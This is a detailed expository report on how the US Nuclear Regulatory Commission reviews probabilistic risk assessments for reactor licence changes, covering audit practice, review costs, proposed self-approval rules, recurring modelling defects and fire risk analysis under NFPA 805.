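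Staff do much of their detailed checking in an audit. They read documents that the licensee has not formally submitted, often through a secure website, and question the analysts who built the model. They can look at full peer review reports, fault trees, cut sets and the calculations behind human error probabilities. They can also ask how the results would change under a different assumption, or compare the results with those from the NRC's own model of the plant. An audit lets staff examine a PRA that they don't hold, but they choose which parts to check, so, like peer review, it covers only a sample.

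Staff can't base an approval on information they have only seen in an audit. If they need it for their decision, the licensee has to submit it formally, often in reply to a written question from the staff called a request for additional information.

The application may not mention the six-hour battery life from the peer review example, since the licensee may not think it important. An auditor who finds it in the blackout model can ask for the calculation. If the answer matters to the decision, the regulator sends a formal question, and the licensee might reply with an engineering analysis or with a new run of the model showing that four hours would make little difference.

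The staff then write a safety evaluation explaining why they approved or refused the request. The legal test is whether there is "reasonable assurance" that the plant can operate without endangering the public, and staff weigh broadly the same considerations as for a new licence. For common requests, they fill in the plant's details on a template so they can concentrate on anything unusual.

Approval often comes with conditions. The NRC may require the licensee to finish some work first, such as installing equipment that the PRA already includes. Under Cusumano's template, the licensee must keep the PRA consistent with the plant as built, operated and maintained. The licensee can use the PRA methods that supported its request, or methods the NRC has approved for general use, but needs permission for any others.

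### How much staff time a review takes

The NRC publishes the staff hours and duration of past reviews. The February 2025 edition of NRC's *Operating Reactor Licensing Resource Estimates* covers reviews that staff completed from 2020 to 2024. The 2022 edition of NRC's *Operating Reactor Licensing Resource Estimates* covers 2018 to 2021. These are the medians:

| Type of request | Reviews completed 2018–2021 | Reviews completed 2020–2024 |
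|---|---|---|
| Any licence amendment | 195 hours, 9.8 months (878 cases) | 184 hours, 9.6 months (803 cases) |
| First adoption of a 50.69 equipment programme | 680 hours, 12.5 months (24 cases) | 654 hours, 12.1 months (27 cases) |
| TSTF-505 completion times | 1,674 hours, 15 months (14 cases) | 1,424 hours, 12.7 months (25 cases) |

In the newer data, a TSTF-505 review took nearly eight times as many staff hours as the median amendment. It also took more staff hours than a small increase in a reactor's licensed power, which took 1,301, though there were only four of those. The difference in calendar time was much smaller, about three months, probably because several specialists work at once and every review involves some waiting for answers.

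At 40 hours a week, 1,424 hours is about 36 person-weeks. A full peer review takes the visiting team 10 to 16 person-weeks before it writes its report, so NRC staff spend more than twice as long on a TSTF-505 request as a peer review team spends on a PRA. But the NRC's total includes project management and engineering questions, and the request usually relies on models of several hazards, each with its own peer review. Staff may therefore spend quite a short time on any one model.

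Licensees pay for this time by the hour. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Energy Innovation Reform Project, lists a discounted rate of $148 an hour for developers of advanced reactors in the 2025 fiscal year, less than half the normal rate. At the normal rate, a median TSTF-505 review would cost the licensee more than $420,000 in NRC fees, and a median amendment more than $54,000. The licensee's own work and the peer reviews are extra.

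The NRC recovers some of the time it spends on review, because a licensee with an approved programme can calculate many repair deadlines without asking the NRC. One-time amendments, which include temporary extensions of these deadlines, took a median of 257 hours. If TSTF-505 replaces six requests of that size at a plant, it saves staff time overall.

TSTF-505 reviews took 15% fewer hours in the newer data than in the older. Duration fell more sharply among the slowest reviews, with the NRC's upper figure, which appears to be the 75th percentile, dropping from 28.7 months to 13.4. Both datasets include the reviews from 2020 and 2021, so the improvement between the earliest and latest reviews may be larger than the difference in medians. The NRC says it has streamlined its work further since then and expects lower costs.

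### The people available to do it

The data sheets don't separate risk analysts' hours from those of other staff, so we can't tell from them how many people can judge a PRA. The agency as a whole has grown and shrunk with expectations for nuclear power. Longstreth and colleagues report that it grew from 3,100 staff in 2005 to more than 4,000 in 2010 as it prepared for many new reactors, most of which were never built. It began cutting staff in 2014.

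Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, called for staff cuts at the NRC outside reactor licensing. It also told the agency to set deadlines for licensing work and to enforce them by capping the fees it can charge. The licensing exemption protects those jobs from layoffs, but experienced analysts can still leave. Meanwhile, the agency has been reorganising and working on more than 25 new rules. Longstreth and colleagues support faster licensing, but they warn of "overcorrection" and want the NRC to have enough staff in key offices.

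The NRC faced political pressure to rely more on PRAs as early as 1998, when Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut its budget by a third unless it adopted a risk-informed approach. The agency's chair replied that the NRC was already developing one.

The NRC is also narrowing the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. In November 2026 it announced a rule to focus the committee on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Longstreth and colleagues had recommended a similar change so that the committee would spend less time on familiar designs.

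### Why the NRC suspended the first version of TSTF-505

The NRC announced the template TSTF-505 Revision 1 in March 2012, together with a model approval for staff to use. While reviewing requests from several licensees, staff found problems that the agency had not dealt with when it accepted the template. The NRC suspended its approval of Revision 1 on 15 November 2016.

The template, TSTF-505, relied on an industry guide, NEI 06-09, which the NRC had accepted in 2007 subject to limitations and conditions. When NEI issued the approved version in October 2012, it put the NRC's evaluation in front of the original guide but did not mark the changes that the conditions required, so readers had to work them out themselves. Staff later concluded that the template did not properly reflect the limitations.

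Most of the NRC's concerns were about loss of function, according to a draft of the Technical Specifications Task Force's *Response to NRC Questions on TSTF-505-A*. A safety system usually has two or more trains, separate sets of equipment that can each do the job. The plant may have several days to repair one failed train, but much less time when all the trains fail and the system loses its function. In an example from Revision 1, a plant with both trains out had one hour, or a longer period that the licensee calculated with its PRA, as long as it had not disabled the second train on purpose.

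A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can give a low risk for running a plant for days without one of its intended layers of protection, if it counts other equipment that could do the same work. The calculation may be right, but the decision to keep running would depend on a model's estimate of the remaining layers.

At a meeting with the NRC in December 2016, the task force and NEI proposed that the industry draft a separate template for these cases, and that new applicants leave the cases out until the NRC had approved the template. The draft list of items to omit for Westinghouse reactors had more than 60 entries, covering systems such as emergency core cooling, service water and battery power. Not all the items involved loss of function. Applicants already under review could decide whether to omit these cases, and the owner of the Vogtle plant in Georgia chose to keep a limited version.

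The NRC's draft of Revision 2, from May 2018, included these protections:

- Licensees could not calculate a longer deadline when every required train was out.
- For a list of less clear-cut cases, each licensee had to show that the system could still do its job and that the PRA modelled the situation properly.
- After an unplanned change in the plant's condition, the licensee had to recalculate the deadline within 12 hours, or within the original fixed limit if that was shorter.
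- If a component failed and nobody yet knew whether its twin had the same defect, the licensee had to allow for common-cause failure.

The possibility of a shared cause can change the answer a lot. In the two-pump example, each pump fails with probability 0.01, and 5% of failures disable both. If a crew takes one pump out for routine maintenance, the other still has about a 1% chance of failing. If the first pump has failed for an unknown reason, there is a 5% chance that the cause is shared, which raises the second pump's chance of failing to about 6%. The plant would then use up its risk budget through that accident sequence about six times faster than during routine maintenance. Under the draft, the licensee could put the higher probability into its calculation or take practical precautions, such as protecting the remaining pump and avoiding work that might trigger a shutdown.

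The suspension is a good argument for reviewing individual requests even after the regulator has approved a general method. The NRC had approved both the guide and the template, but found the mismatch only when its staff tried to apply them to real plants.

### Letting licensees approve more of their own changes

Under 10 CFR 50.59, the rule on changes that need no prior approval, a licensee checks a proposed change against eight criteria and needs an amendment if the change meets any of them. Two of the criteria cover changes that would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident or in the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions. When the Commission last rewrote the rule, in 1999, it did not let licensees use PRA results to judge whether a change meets these two criteria, but left open the possibility of allowing this later.

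The July 2026 proposal would allow it through a new paragraph, 50.59(e), according to NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The PRA would have to cover the proposed change fully, and the NRC must have already found the PRA acceptable when approving an earlier application. The licensee would also have to maintain defence in depth and safety margins, and the other six criteria would still apply.

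The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) gives the numerical limits, all per reactor per year:

| Measure | Largest increase from one change | Limit on the plant's total |
|---|---|---|
| CDF | 5 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| LERF | 5 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |

The limits on each change are half those for the smallest category of amendment request under Regulatory Guide 1.174. The proposal also requires the plant's total risk to stay below a ceiling, which the guide doesn't normally require in that category. For a plant at the average reported CDF of 5 in 100,000, the largest permitted change would raise CDF by 1%. The plant could make almost a hundred such changes before its CDF reached the ceiling.

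The main difference is who checks the estimate. In the earlier valve example, operators would open the valve by hand instead of having it open automatically. If the licensee assumes that operators fail once in 1,000 attempts, it calculates that the CDF would rise by 3 in 10 million, which is under the limit. If they would really fail once in 100 attempts, the increase is 3 in a million, six times the limit. In an amendment review, NRC staff could question the assumption before the licensee changed the valve. Under the proposal, the licensee would make the decision itself, and an inspector might look at it later.

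The NRC argues that PRAs have matured since 1999. A PRA covers the whole plant and can reveal weaknesses that a deterministic analysis misses, and the agency already relies on PRAs for maintenance rules, fire protection and inspections. It expects the new route to make decisions more consistent and to reduce the time spent on changes that hardly matter. The route would be voluntary and the deterministic requirements would stay in place, so the NRC says it isn't trying to "re-license plants on a probabilistic basis".

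In NRC's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026), Mike Franovich, the incoming head of the NRC's research office, credited much of this maturity to the PRA standards and peer review. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reported that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, promoted the wider package of rules as a way to remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The NRC estimates that the package would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion. That figure covers 17 sets of changes, so we can infer little from it about the value of this one.

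The advisory committee supported the package "at a high level". It acknowledged that using the PRA directly raises questions about its quality, its uncertainty and the effect of updates made since the NRC accepted it, but thought that decades of "recurring peer reviews" showed how to manage them. That may be too optimistic, because NRC staff had said in 2014 that repeat reviews of a whole PRA seemed to be rare, and a licensee can update its model a good deal without triggering a new review.

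The requirement for earlier acceptance has a similar weakness, because a model that was good enough for categorizing equipment may be too crude for assessing a change to one valve. The proposal addresses this by requiring the model to cover the change fully, but the licensee decides whether it does.

The committee's main reservation was about defence in depth and safety margins. The NRC's draft guidance covers the PRA and the numerical limits in detail, but for defence in depth it mostly calls for "documentation and justification" that the licensee has maintained it. These questions take considerable judgement, and NRC staff now check the licensee's answers when they review an amendment request. The committee therefore wanted the NRC to focus on these questions in its early audits of changes that licensees approve themselves, and to revise the guidance if the audits revealed problems.

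The proposal is sensible, but auditors would find a bad assessment only after the plant had been running with the change.

The committee also worried about contradictions in such a broad, quickly drafted package. Miranda McGuire of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a non-profit group that works on advanced reactors, raised the same concern in a public comment and asked the NRC to make sure that "guardrails remain". In its presentation on the proposal, also called *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the NRC itself asked whether the 50.59 changes would work for plants with digital systems.

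### Approving a company's checks instead of each model

The same package would loosen control of the computer models in a plant's safety analysis, such as the one that calculates how hot the fuel gets after a pipe breaks. Now, a licensee can change such a method without approval only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, or if the NRC has already approved the new method for that use. The Commission wanted to protect the safety margins built into the old methods because its licensing decisions depended on them.

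Changing the calculation method can hide the effect of changing the plant. Suppose the old method predicts a peak fuel temperature of 1,100°C, and a more realistic one predicts 1,000°C for the same plant. A change to the plant then adds 50°C. An engineer who compares the old result with a new calculation for the modified plant sees a fall from 1,100°C to 1,050°C, even though the modification raised the temperature. NRC staff warned in 1997 that such comparisons were not valid and that licensees should use the same method for the original and modified plant.

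Proposed 10 CFR 50.221 would let a licensee set up its own programme for checking models. The programme would have three parts:

- **Verification:** checking that the software solves its equations correctly.
- **Validation:** comparing its predictions with experiments or plant data.
- **Uncertainty quantification:** estimating how far off the predictions might be.

The NRC proposes to approve the programme for a particular method. The licensee could then change the method without further approval, as long as the new version passed the programme's tests. The tests would have to be stricter where an error could do more harm. The NRC argues that the present rule discourages licensees from adopting better software, and it points to similar moves by the Food and Drug Administration and in aviation. It accepts that no single programme would suit every model, because the physics and the sources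 of error differ too much.

The NRC thinks the approach could be especially useful for new types of reactor, whose owners could improve their models as operating data came in. But its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought that established companies would find it easier, because they already have the test data and experience to validate a model. Both could be right at different times, since a new reactor's owner has little data to validate a model against at first and more after some years of operation.

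The committee also wanted the guidance to define "modeling and simulation", with PRAs among the examples. If the NRC agrees, a licensee could in principle use its own programme to approve changes to its PRA methods, then use the revised PRA to approve changes to the plant. The NRC would have accepted an earlier version of the model and the process for revising it, but might not have examined the version used for a particular decision.

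The NRC has changed its timetable for the package at least once. In February, its *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) appears to have given 23 November as the target date for final publication. By August, the expected date was December, according to ANS's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026). The package was not yet final in late October, when the NRC completed its first major reactor rule under the executive order. That rule lets applicants reuse test data from government reactor projects, according to gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026).

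## Defects that reviewers keep finding

Peer reviewers and NRC staff tend to find the same mistakes in one PRA after another. K. N. Fleming, a consultant who had built and reviewed several industry PRAs, catalogued the frequent ones in NRC's *Issues and Recommendations for Advancement of PRA Technology in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2003), a report for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Soon afterwards, the NRC team that spent a week at each of five plants recorded where the models fell short of the ASME standard. Tschiltz gives rough counts:

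| What the team looked for | Plants that had done it |
|---|---|
| A list of the key sources of model uncertainty | None of the 5 |
| A test of how much those uncertainties affect the results | 1, at the lowest grade |
| A CDF that fully reflects uncertainty in the data, including uncertainty that several components share | 1 |
| A minimum probability for several human errors in one accident | 1 |
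| Every event that could upset more than one reactor at once | None of the sites with several reactors |
| A discussion of the key uncertainties in LERF | None of the 5 |

The licensees finished these models before the NRC proposed its definitions of "key" uncertainties and assumptions. The counts are also two decades old, and outsiders can't easily compile newer ones because licensees treat peer review reports as proprietary. But NRC staff still look for the same defects. *Susquehanna Steam Electric Station, Units 1 and 2* (Klett, 2021) set out a plan for 21 people to audit a TSTF-505 request over six months. The staff wanted the licensee's records on key assumptions, equipment shared between the two reactors, portable equipment, and the procedures for keeping the PRA up to date.

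### Operator actions treated as independent

In many accident sequences, the operators get more than one chance to prevent core damage. Analysts estimate the probability of each error separately, and the software multiplies them. Two errors with probabilities of 0.01 are then calculated to occur together once in 10,000 times. But the same crew usually performs both actions, often minutes apart and using the same instruments. If the operators missed the first action because they misunderstood the accident, they will probably miss the second too.

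The NRC's 1983 handbook on human error, known as THERP after its method, has formulas for the probability of failing at a second action after failing at the first. In these formulas, N is the probability of failing at the second action considered alone.

| Dependence between the actions | Chance of failing the second after failing the first | Value if N is 0.01 | Both fail, per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
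| None | N | 0.01 | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.06 | 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.15 | 15 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.505 | 50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100 |

With high dependence, both actions fail about 5 times in 1,000, which is fifty times the estimate for independent actions. Suppose the licensee in the two-pump example adds a second manual backup. If the analyst treats the new action as independent of the first, the estimated frequency of core damage falls from about 6 in 10 million per year to 6 in a billion. With high dependence, it falls only to 3 in 10 million.

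Fleming called poor treatment of this dependence one of the most common difficulties, "shared by most if not all existing PRAs". He thought it probably mattered more than the well-known difficulty of modelling errors of commission. Analysts had little guidance on estimating the second error, and they still choose the level of dependence by judgement. In this example, the results for low and high dependence differ by a factor of eight.

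To find missed dependence between human errors, a reviewer can ask the analysts to raise all the human error probabilities and run the model again. With the normal values, cut sets that contain several errors may have such low frequencies that the software discards them. With the higher values they reappear, and the reviewer can ask who would perform each action, when, and in response to which alarm. The NRC's handbook for its own analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), has a section on this dependence.

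Errors made before an accident can also be linked. A technician who calibrates every water-level sensor with the same faulty instrument can disable several safety systems in one shift. At the five plants, analysts had searched for such work practices only cursorily, if at all, even though Tschiltz considered them typically more important than isolated mistakes.

### Failure data that components share

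The earlier example of two valves with shared failure data allowed only two failure rates. Analysts more often use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. They describe the distribution's width with an error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median.

For an error factor of 10, the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ = ln(10) ÷ 1.645, or about 1.40. The mean of the squared failure probability is larger than the square of the mean by a factor of exp(σ²), which is about 7. So if each valve has a mean failure probability of 0.001, multiplying the means gives a joint probability of 1 in a million, but the correct mean is about 7 in a million. With an error factor of 3, the distribution is narrower and the correction factor is only about 1.6.

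The mistake matters most for valves that separate high-pressure reactor water from low-pressure pipes outside the containment. If two of them fail, a pipe can burst and radioactive material can bypass the containment. These accidents may be rare, but they count directly towards LERF. Fleming reported that peer reviewers had found LERFs three to ten times too low because of this mistake. For a pair of valves, underestimates of that size correspond to error factors of roughly 6 to 12.

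This is one of the easier defects to find. The reviewer looks for cut sets that use the same failure rate more than once, then checks whether the software draws one random value for all the identical components or a separate value for each. A licensee that reports only a point estimate of CDF or LERF may not have made the correction.

### Success criteria without support

Analysts often follow an accident sequence for 24 hours and count it as a success if the core is still under water. Fleming found sequences counted as successes while the reactor was still losing water through a leaking steam generator. If such a sequence occurs 4 times in a million years and the crew would fail to stop the leak one time in ten, the estimated core damage frequency is too low by 0.4 per million years. A reviewer can find this defect by asking what state the plant is in after 24 hours and what has to happen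 next.

Other success criteria rest on calculations for a different plant, or on a claim that equipment will keep working in steam, heat or debris. According to Tschiltz, the NRC team found physical effects at each of the five plants that might have mattered. It was hard to tell whether the analysts had considered these effects, because the analysts seldom wrote down why they left one out. Where experts disagreed about the right method, most licensees had not tried the alternative. Most also said they had not used expert judgement, although they had clearly used judgement throughout the model. Peer reviewers had accepted this because they took "expert judgement" to mean only a formal survey of experts.

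### Missing initiating events

A risk model that leaves an initiating event off its list also leaves out every accident that would follow from it. Fleming found a "disturbingly large variability" in how analysts treated failures of support systems. Some lists included only the loss of grid power and of two cooling water systems. Others covered each electrical supply separately, and a few covered the loss of two supplies at once. When analysts modelled these events well, the events tended to dominate the core damage frequency from internal events, so a short list can make a plant look much safer than it is.

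Analysts also miscalculate how often support systems fail. In a PRA, a cooling pump typically has to run for 24 hours after a shutdown. But when the pump's failure starts the accident, it can happen at any time during the year. At a rate of 1 failure per 100,000 hours, the probability of failure is 0.00024 over 24 hours, but the frequency is about 0.088 per year. An analyst who reuses the 24-hour figure underestimates the frequency of the initiating event by a factor of 365.

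At sites with several reactors, analysts may also assume that one reactor can borrow a generator from its neighbour, but a grid failure can leave both needing it. Fleming thought analysts gave too much credit for the extra equipment and paid too little attention to harmful interactions between reactors.

Analysts can reasonably leave out events that are too unlikely to matter. But Fleming noted that licensees seldom carried forward their early notes on these decisions, so a later reviewer may be unable to tell whether a change to the plant has undermined the original reason. To find missing events, reviewers need to go through the plant's support systems one by one, preferably with the engineers who look after them. Comparing the list of events with another plant's helps less, because the connections between systems differ so much from plant to plant.

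### Optimistic credit for portable equipment

After Fukushima, US licensees bought portable generators, pumps and compressors under a programme called FLEX, so that crews could cool the reactor if the installed equipment failed. Licensees then wanted to include this equipment in their PRAs, which is reasonable because it exists and could help. Including it also lowers the calculated CDF, which allows longer repair times under TSTF-505.

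An early proposal started with a 10% chance that the crew would fail to deploy the portable equipment and a 10% chance that each set of equipment would not work. In December 2015, NRC staff objected that the figure for human error was "not supported by any analyses or data". Two years later, *Modeling of Portable Mitigation Equipment in PRA* (Presley, 2017), a presentation from the research institute EPRI, still described the industry's failure data as extremely limited.

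The owners' groups then collected records from 99 plants, covering 794 reported problems up to about 2019. Linthicum and Powell, in *FLEX Equipment Reliability Data*, give the resulting failure probabilities, which include these:

| Portable equipment | Fails to start | Fails during 24 hours of running |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel generator | 4.4% | 25% |
| Diesel-driven pump | 3.4% | 37% |
| Air compressor | 2.5% | 68% |

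Suppose blackouts contribute 10 in a million per year to a plant's CDF before the analyst counts a portable generator. If the crew and the generator each fail 10% of the time, the contribution falls to 1.9 in a million. If the generator instead fails about 28% of the time, as in the industry data, the contribution falls only to 3.5 in a million. If the crew's failure rate also rises to 50%, the contribution is 6.4 in a million.

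The data are rough. Crews seldom run the equipment for more than an hour in a test, so a few failures produce a high failure rate. Linthicum and Powell hope that the rates will fall as plants fix early problems. But the data may also be too favourable. Analysts estimated the number of starts from maintenance schedules, and in June 2020 NRC auditors questioned whether the scheduled tasks represented real starts. If some didn't, the true chance of failing to start is higher. Montecalvo (2020), in *NRC's audit results for the PWROG's FLEX OpE data collection and analysis*, added that the draft study did not cover common-cause failure or time out of service. In that draft, portable diesel generators failed to start three times as often as installed ones and failed while running five times as often.

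Human error is harder to estimate. The crew has to decide to use the portable equipment, move it, connect it and keep it running, possibly outdoors in a storm. The NRC has acknowledged that current knowledge of human reliability "does not fully support" including this equipment in PRAs. Hurricane Andrew, which hit the Turkey Point plant in Florida in 1992, gives some idea of the conditions. *Qualitative PRA Insights from Operational Events* (Siu, Gifford and colleagues, 2018) reports that staff could not safely go outside during the storm, few vehicles survived, and debris blocked the roads. Even replacement parts that looked intact needed testing. The crew still kept both reactors safe, so it would also be wrong to assume that a crew is certain to fail.

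A reviewer should therefore ask for the data behind the equipment's failure rate and a separate analysis of each step the crew must perform. The analysis should assume the weather and damage that would accompany the accident, since equipment that works in a fair-weather test may fail in those conditions.

### Assumptions that nobody tested

None of the five plants had properly identified its key sources of model uncertainty. One licensee tried to do so by applying the NRC's definition literally. According to Tschiltz, its list included features that few analysts would consider key and left out some that analysts would expect.

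The NRC was already preparing guidance, which it published in 2009 as NUREG-1855 and revised in 2017. The guide separates uncertainty into three types:

- **Parameter uncertainty** concerns the value of an input, such as how often a pump fails.
- **Model uncertainty** concerns how to represent something, such as how badly a pump's seals will leak.
- **Completeness uncertainty** concerns what the model leaves out.

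For model uncertainty, the analyst tests reasonable alternatives to the assumptions behind the request. An assumption is key if an alternative could change the decision. Suppose a request adds 0.7 in a million per year to the CDF if the plant's batteries last six hours, but 1.3 in a million if they last four. The six-hour battery life is then a key assumption, because assuming four hours moves the request from Region III to Region II. For a request that doesn't affect blackouts, the same assumption may not matter.

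This procedure is much better than reporting a wide range with no explanation. But it works only for assumptions the analyst has noticed, and testing them one at a time can miss a combination that would cross the limit. It also doesn't help with accidents that are missing from the model. For known gaps, NUREG-1855 lets the analyst use a deliberately pessimistic estimate or narrow the request so that the gap doesn't affect it.

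### Models that no longer match the plant

A PRA can be wrong because the plant has changed. Fleming found that the most successful licensees had system engineers and operators regularly check parts of the model, but that PRA groups often lacked the resources to keep everything current. At most of the five pilot plants, the licensee had no process for adding up the effects of changes waiting to go into the PRA, or for checking whether an updated model undermined earlier decisions.

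Old data can hide that equipment has become less reliable. If a pump failed in 1% of its starts for 15 years and in 4% for the next 5, the average over all 20 years is 1.75%, less than half the current rate. Each extra year of records also makes the estimate look more certain. A reviewer can ask for yearly failure counts, but the maintenance staff are more likely to know why the pump got worse.

Poor documentation makes all these defects harder to find. NRC staff found gaps in the description of accident sequences at nearly every pilot plant, and little evidence that anyone had checked the human error probabilities against the plant's own experience. Fleming described tables of computer output that analysts had pasted in without discussion. He also warned that large models, modified over the years by different people, could contain logic errors that nobody noticed until someone used the model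 in a new way.

### What a checklist can catch

Some defects leave an obvious gap in the paperwork, while others are visible only to someone who knows how the plant works. Most are a mixture of the two:

| Defect | What a checklist can show | What takes knowledge of the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Linked operator errors | Whether analysts searched for them | Whether one misunderstanding would cause both errors |
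| Shared failure data | Whether the calculation uses one value for identical components | Very little |
| Success criteria | Whether there is a supporting calculation | Whether the equipment would really cope |
| Initiating events | Whether the usual categories are there | Which support-system failures would upset this plant |
| Portable equipment | Whether the licensee used industry data | Whether the crew could connect it in time |
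| Key assumptions | Whether there is a list, with tests | Whether the list contains the right ones |
| Outdated model | When the licensee last updated it | Whether it matches the pipes, wiring and procedures |
| Documentation | Which explanations are missing | Whether the explanations are true |

The ASME/ANS standard is most useful for the middle column. It requires the licensee to produce a calculation or a list, which a reviewer with the right experience can question. A reviewer who only confirms that the document exists will miss the more important errors.

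Fleming also pointed out a gap in both kinds of check. Peer reviewers had no structured way to judge whether a plant's CDF made sense compared with those of other plants. By 2003, many pressurised-water reactors reported similar CDFs, including South Texas, whose CDF should have been noticeably lower. South Texas had three or four sets of some safety equipment where most of the others had two, was at lower risk from earthquakes, and could protect its pump seals during a blackout.

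Fleming suspected an unconscious bias. Licensees had worked hard to reduce the largest contributors to their calculated risk, partly by improving plants and partly by refining assumptions. Nobody had made a similar effort to find small contributors whose risk had been underestimated. He expected calculated core damage frequencies to rise as licensees filled the gaps in their models. He also expected licensees to be reluctant to announce the increases, because they might have to recheck every decision that relied on the old figures.

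### Accidents missing from the models

Operating experience gives some idea of what PRAs have left out. The NRC has examined more than 900 accident precursors dating back to 1969. These are events that bring a plant part of the way to core damage. In an interview for Fleming's report, NRC staff said that roughly 20% of precursors involved initiating events, sequences or plant conditions that PRAs did not normally include. Those precursors need not represent 20% of the risk. But a peer reviewer who compares a PRA with current practice has little reason to object to an omission that every other plant's PRA shares.

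One example came to light in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where acid from leaking reactor water had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. PRAs at the time did not include this kind of vessel failure. Engineers had assessed the risk of cracks in the lid's nozzles, but Fleming concluded that they had considered too few ways for the damage to develop and had relied too much on visual inspections to catch anything unexpected.

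In December 1999, a storm cut off grid power to the Blayais nuclear plant in France and drove waves over its dyke. The water flooded two reactor units and disabled some of their emergency pumps, and the site lost road access. Siu and colleagues report that the event apparently had little effect on PRA practice until 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami left several reactors at Fukushima flooded and without power at the same time, at a site that was hard to reach. Specialists already knew about part of this problem, since Fleming had written in 2003 that PRAs seldom if ever considered simultaneous accidents at two or more reactors. But analysts calculated core damage frequency one reactor at a time, and the NRC judged the results the same way, so a PRA could omit these accidents and still pass review.

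Reviewers can also miss a fault in the plant itself. In January 2014, heavy rain backed up through blocked drains at the St. Lucie plant in Florida and entered a building that contained emergency cooling pumps through electrical conduits that should have had flood barriers. The barriers had been missing since modifications in 1978 and 1982, and inspectors who walked through the plant in 2012 to check its flood protection had not noticed. The operators controlled the water and the reactor kept running. Until then, a risk model based on the plant's design would have wrongly included the barriers.

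A risk calculation can understate the danger that an event like this revealed. Siu and colleagues explain that the NRC's precursor analyses consider what would have happened if more equipment had failed at random, but not what would have happened if the storm had been worse. A flood that stops just below the emergency pumps can therefore receive a low score.

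## Fire risk models and the move to NFPA 805

A single fire can disable both a nuclear plant's safety equipment and its backups. Two pumps may be in separate rooms, but if their cables run through the same room, a fire there can disable both. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to check for air leaks where cables passed through a wall, and set fire to the sealing material. The fire burned for about seven hours, damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled one reactor's emergency cooling systems. Operators used other pumps to keep the core covered with water.

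Nobody had an accepted way to calculate fire risk at the time, so the NRC wrote prescriptive rules. Appendix R, which it issued in 1980, gave licensees three main ways to protect duplicate shutdown equipment in the same area. They could separate the two sets with a three-hour fire barrier. If they added detectors and automatic sprinklers or a similar suppression system, they could instead use a one-hour barrier or 20 feet of space free of combustible material.

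An inspector can check compliance with these rules using a tape measure. But the rules treat a cable whose failure would lead to core damage much the same as one that hardly matters, and many plants had installed their cables before the rules existed. In the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2011), Chairman Gregory Jaczko wrote that the agency had "struggled since the Browns Ferry fire" to develop comprehensive fire regulations.

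### What the 2004 rule offered

In June 2004 the NRC adopted 10 CFR 50.48(c), which lets plants choose to follow NFPA 805, a standard from the National Fire Protection Association, instead of the prescriptive requirements. For example, a licensee using NFPA 805 can leave two cables 12 feet apart instead of the required 20 if it shows that this adds little risk compared with following the old rules, and that enough layers of protection and safety margin remain.

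While a plant was moving to NFPA 805, the NRC would not normally penalise fire protection violations that the licensee found itself, as long as they were not wilful or highly dangerous and the licensee took temporary precautions. Some older violations also qualified. This policy encouraged licensees to look for problems, but it also gave those with known violations a reason to switch.

### How a fire PRA works

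The main method is NUREG/CR-6850, which the NRC's research office and EPRI published together in September 2005. The analyst divides the plant into compartments, lists the equipment that could affect the reactor and traces its cables from room to room. For each possible fire, the analyst then estimates:

- **Ignition frequency:** how often a fire starts in a particular cabinet, pump or pile of rubbish, based on industry fire records.
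- **Heat release and spread:** how fast the fire grows, how hot it gets and whether it reaches nearby cables.
- **Detection and suppression:** whether someone puts the fire out before it damages those cables.
- **Circuit failure:** what the damaged cables do. A broken circuit may stop a pump, but a live wire that touches another wire can also start a pump or open a valve. Engineers call this spurious operation.
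- **Operator response:** whether the crew can still protect the core despite smoke, missing equipment and false instrument readings.

The analyst then feeds the results into the internal-events model.

Suppose a fire starts in an electrical cabinet below a tray of cables. If the fire is severe enough, the crew has 10 minutes to control it before the cables fail. NUREG-2169, a 2014 update of the fire data, gives an average suppression time of about 10 minutes for electrical fires outside the control room. The chance that such a fire is still burning after *t* minutes is exp(−0.0975*t*), or 0.38 after 10 minutes. The other values here are illustrative:

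| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| A fire starts in the cabinet | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| It is severe enough to threaten the cables | 0.1 |
| The crew fails to control it in time | 0.38 |
| Cable damage makes a valve open | 0.3 |
| The remaining equipment and operators fail to protect the core | 0.1 |
| **Core damage by this route** | **about 1.1 in a million per year** |

The inputs are multiplied together, so if the middle three values are each twice as high as they should be, the result is eight times too high. Several cautious assumptions can therefore produce a very pessimistic answer, even if each looks reasonable alone. Time also matters a lot. If the crew had 15 minutes instead of 10, the chance of failing to control the fire would drop to 0.23.

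### A backlog until 2019

*Risk-Informed, Performance-Based Fire Protection Implementation (NFPA 805)*, an October 2016 NRC status report, reports that licensees of 51 reactor units told the agency they intended to adopt NFPA 805. It mentions three withdrawals in one place and names six withdrawn units in another, including some that had shut down permanently.

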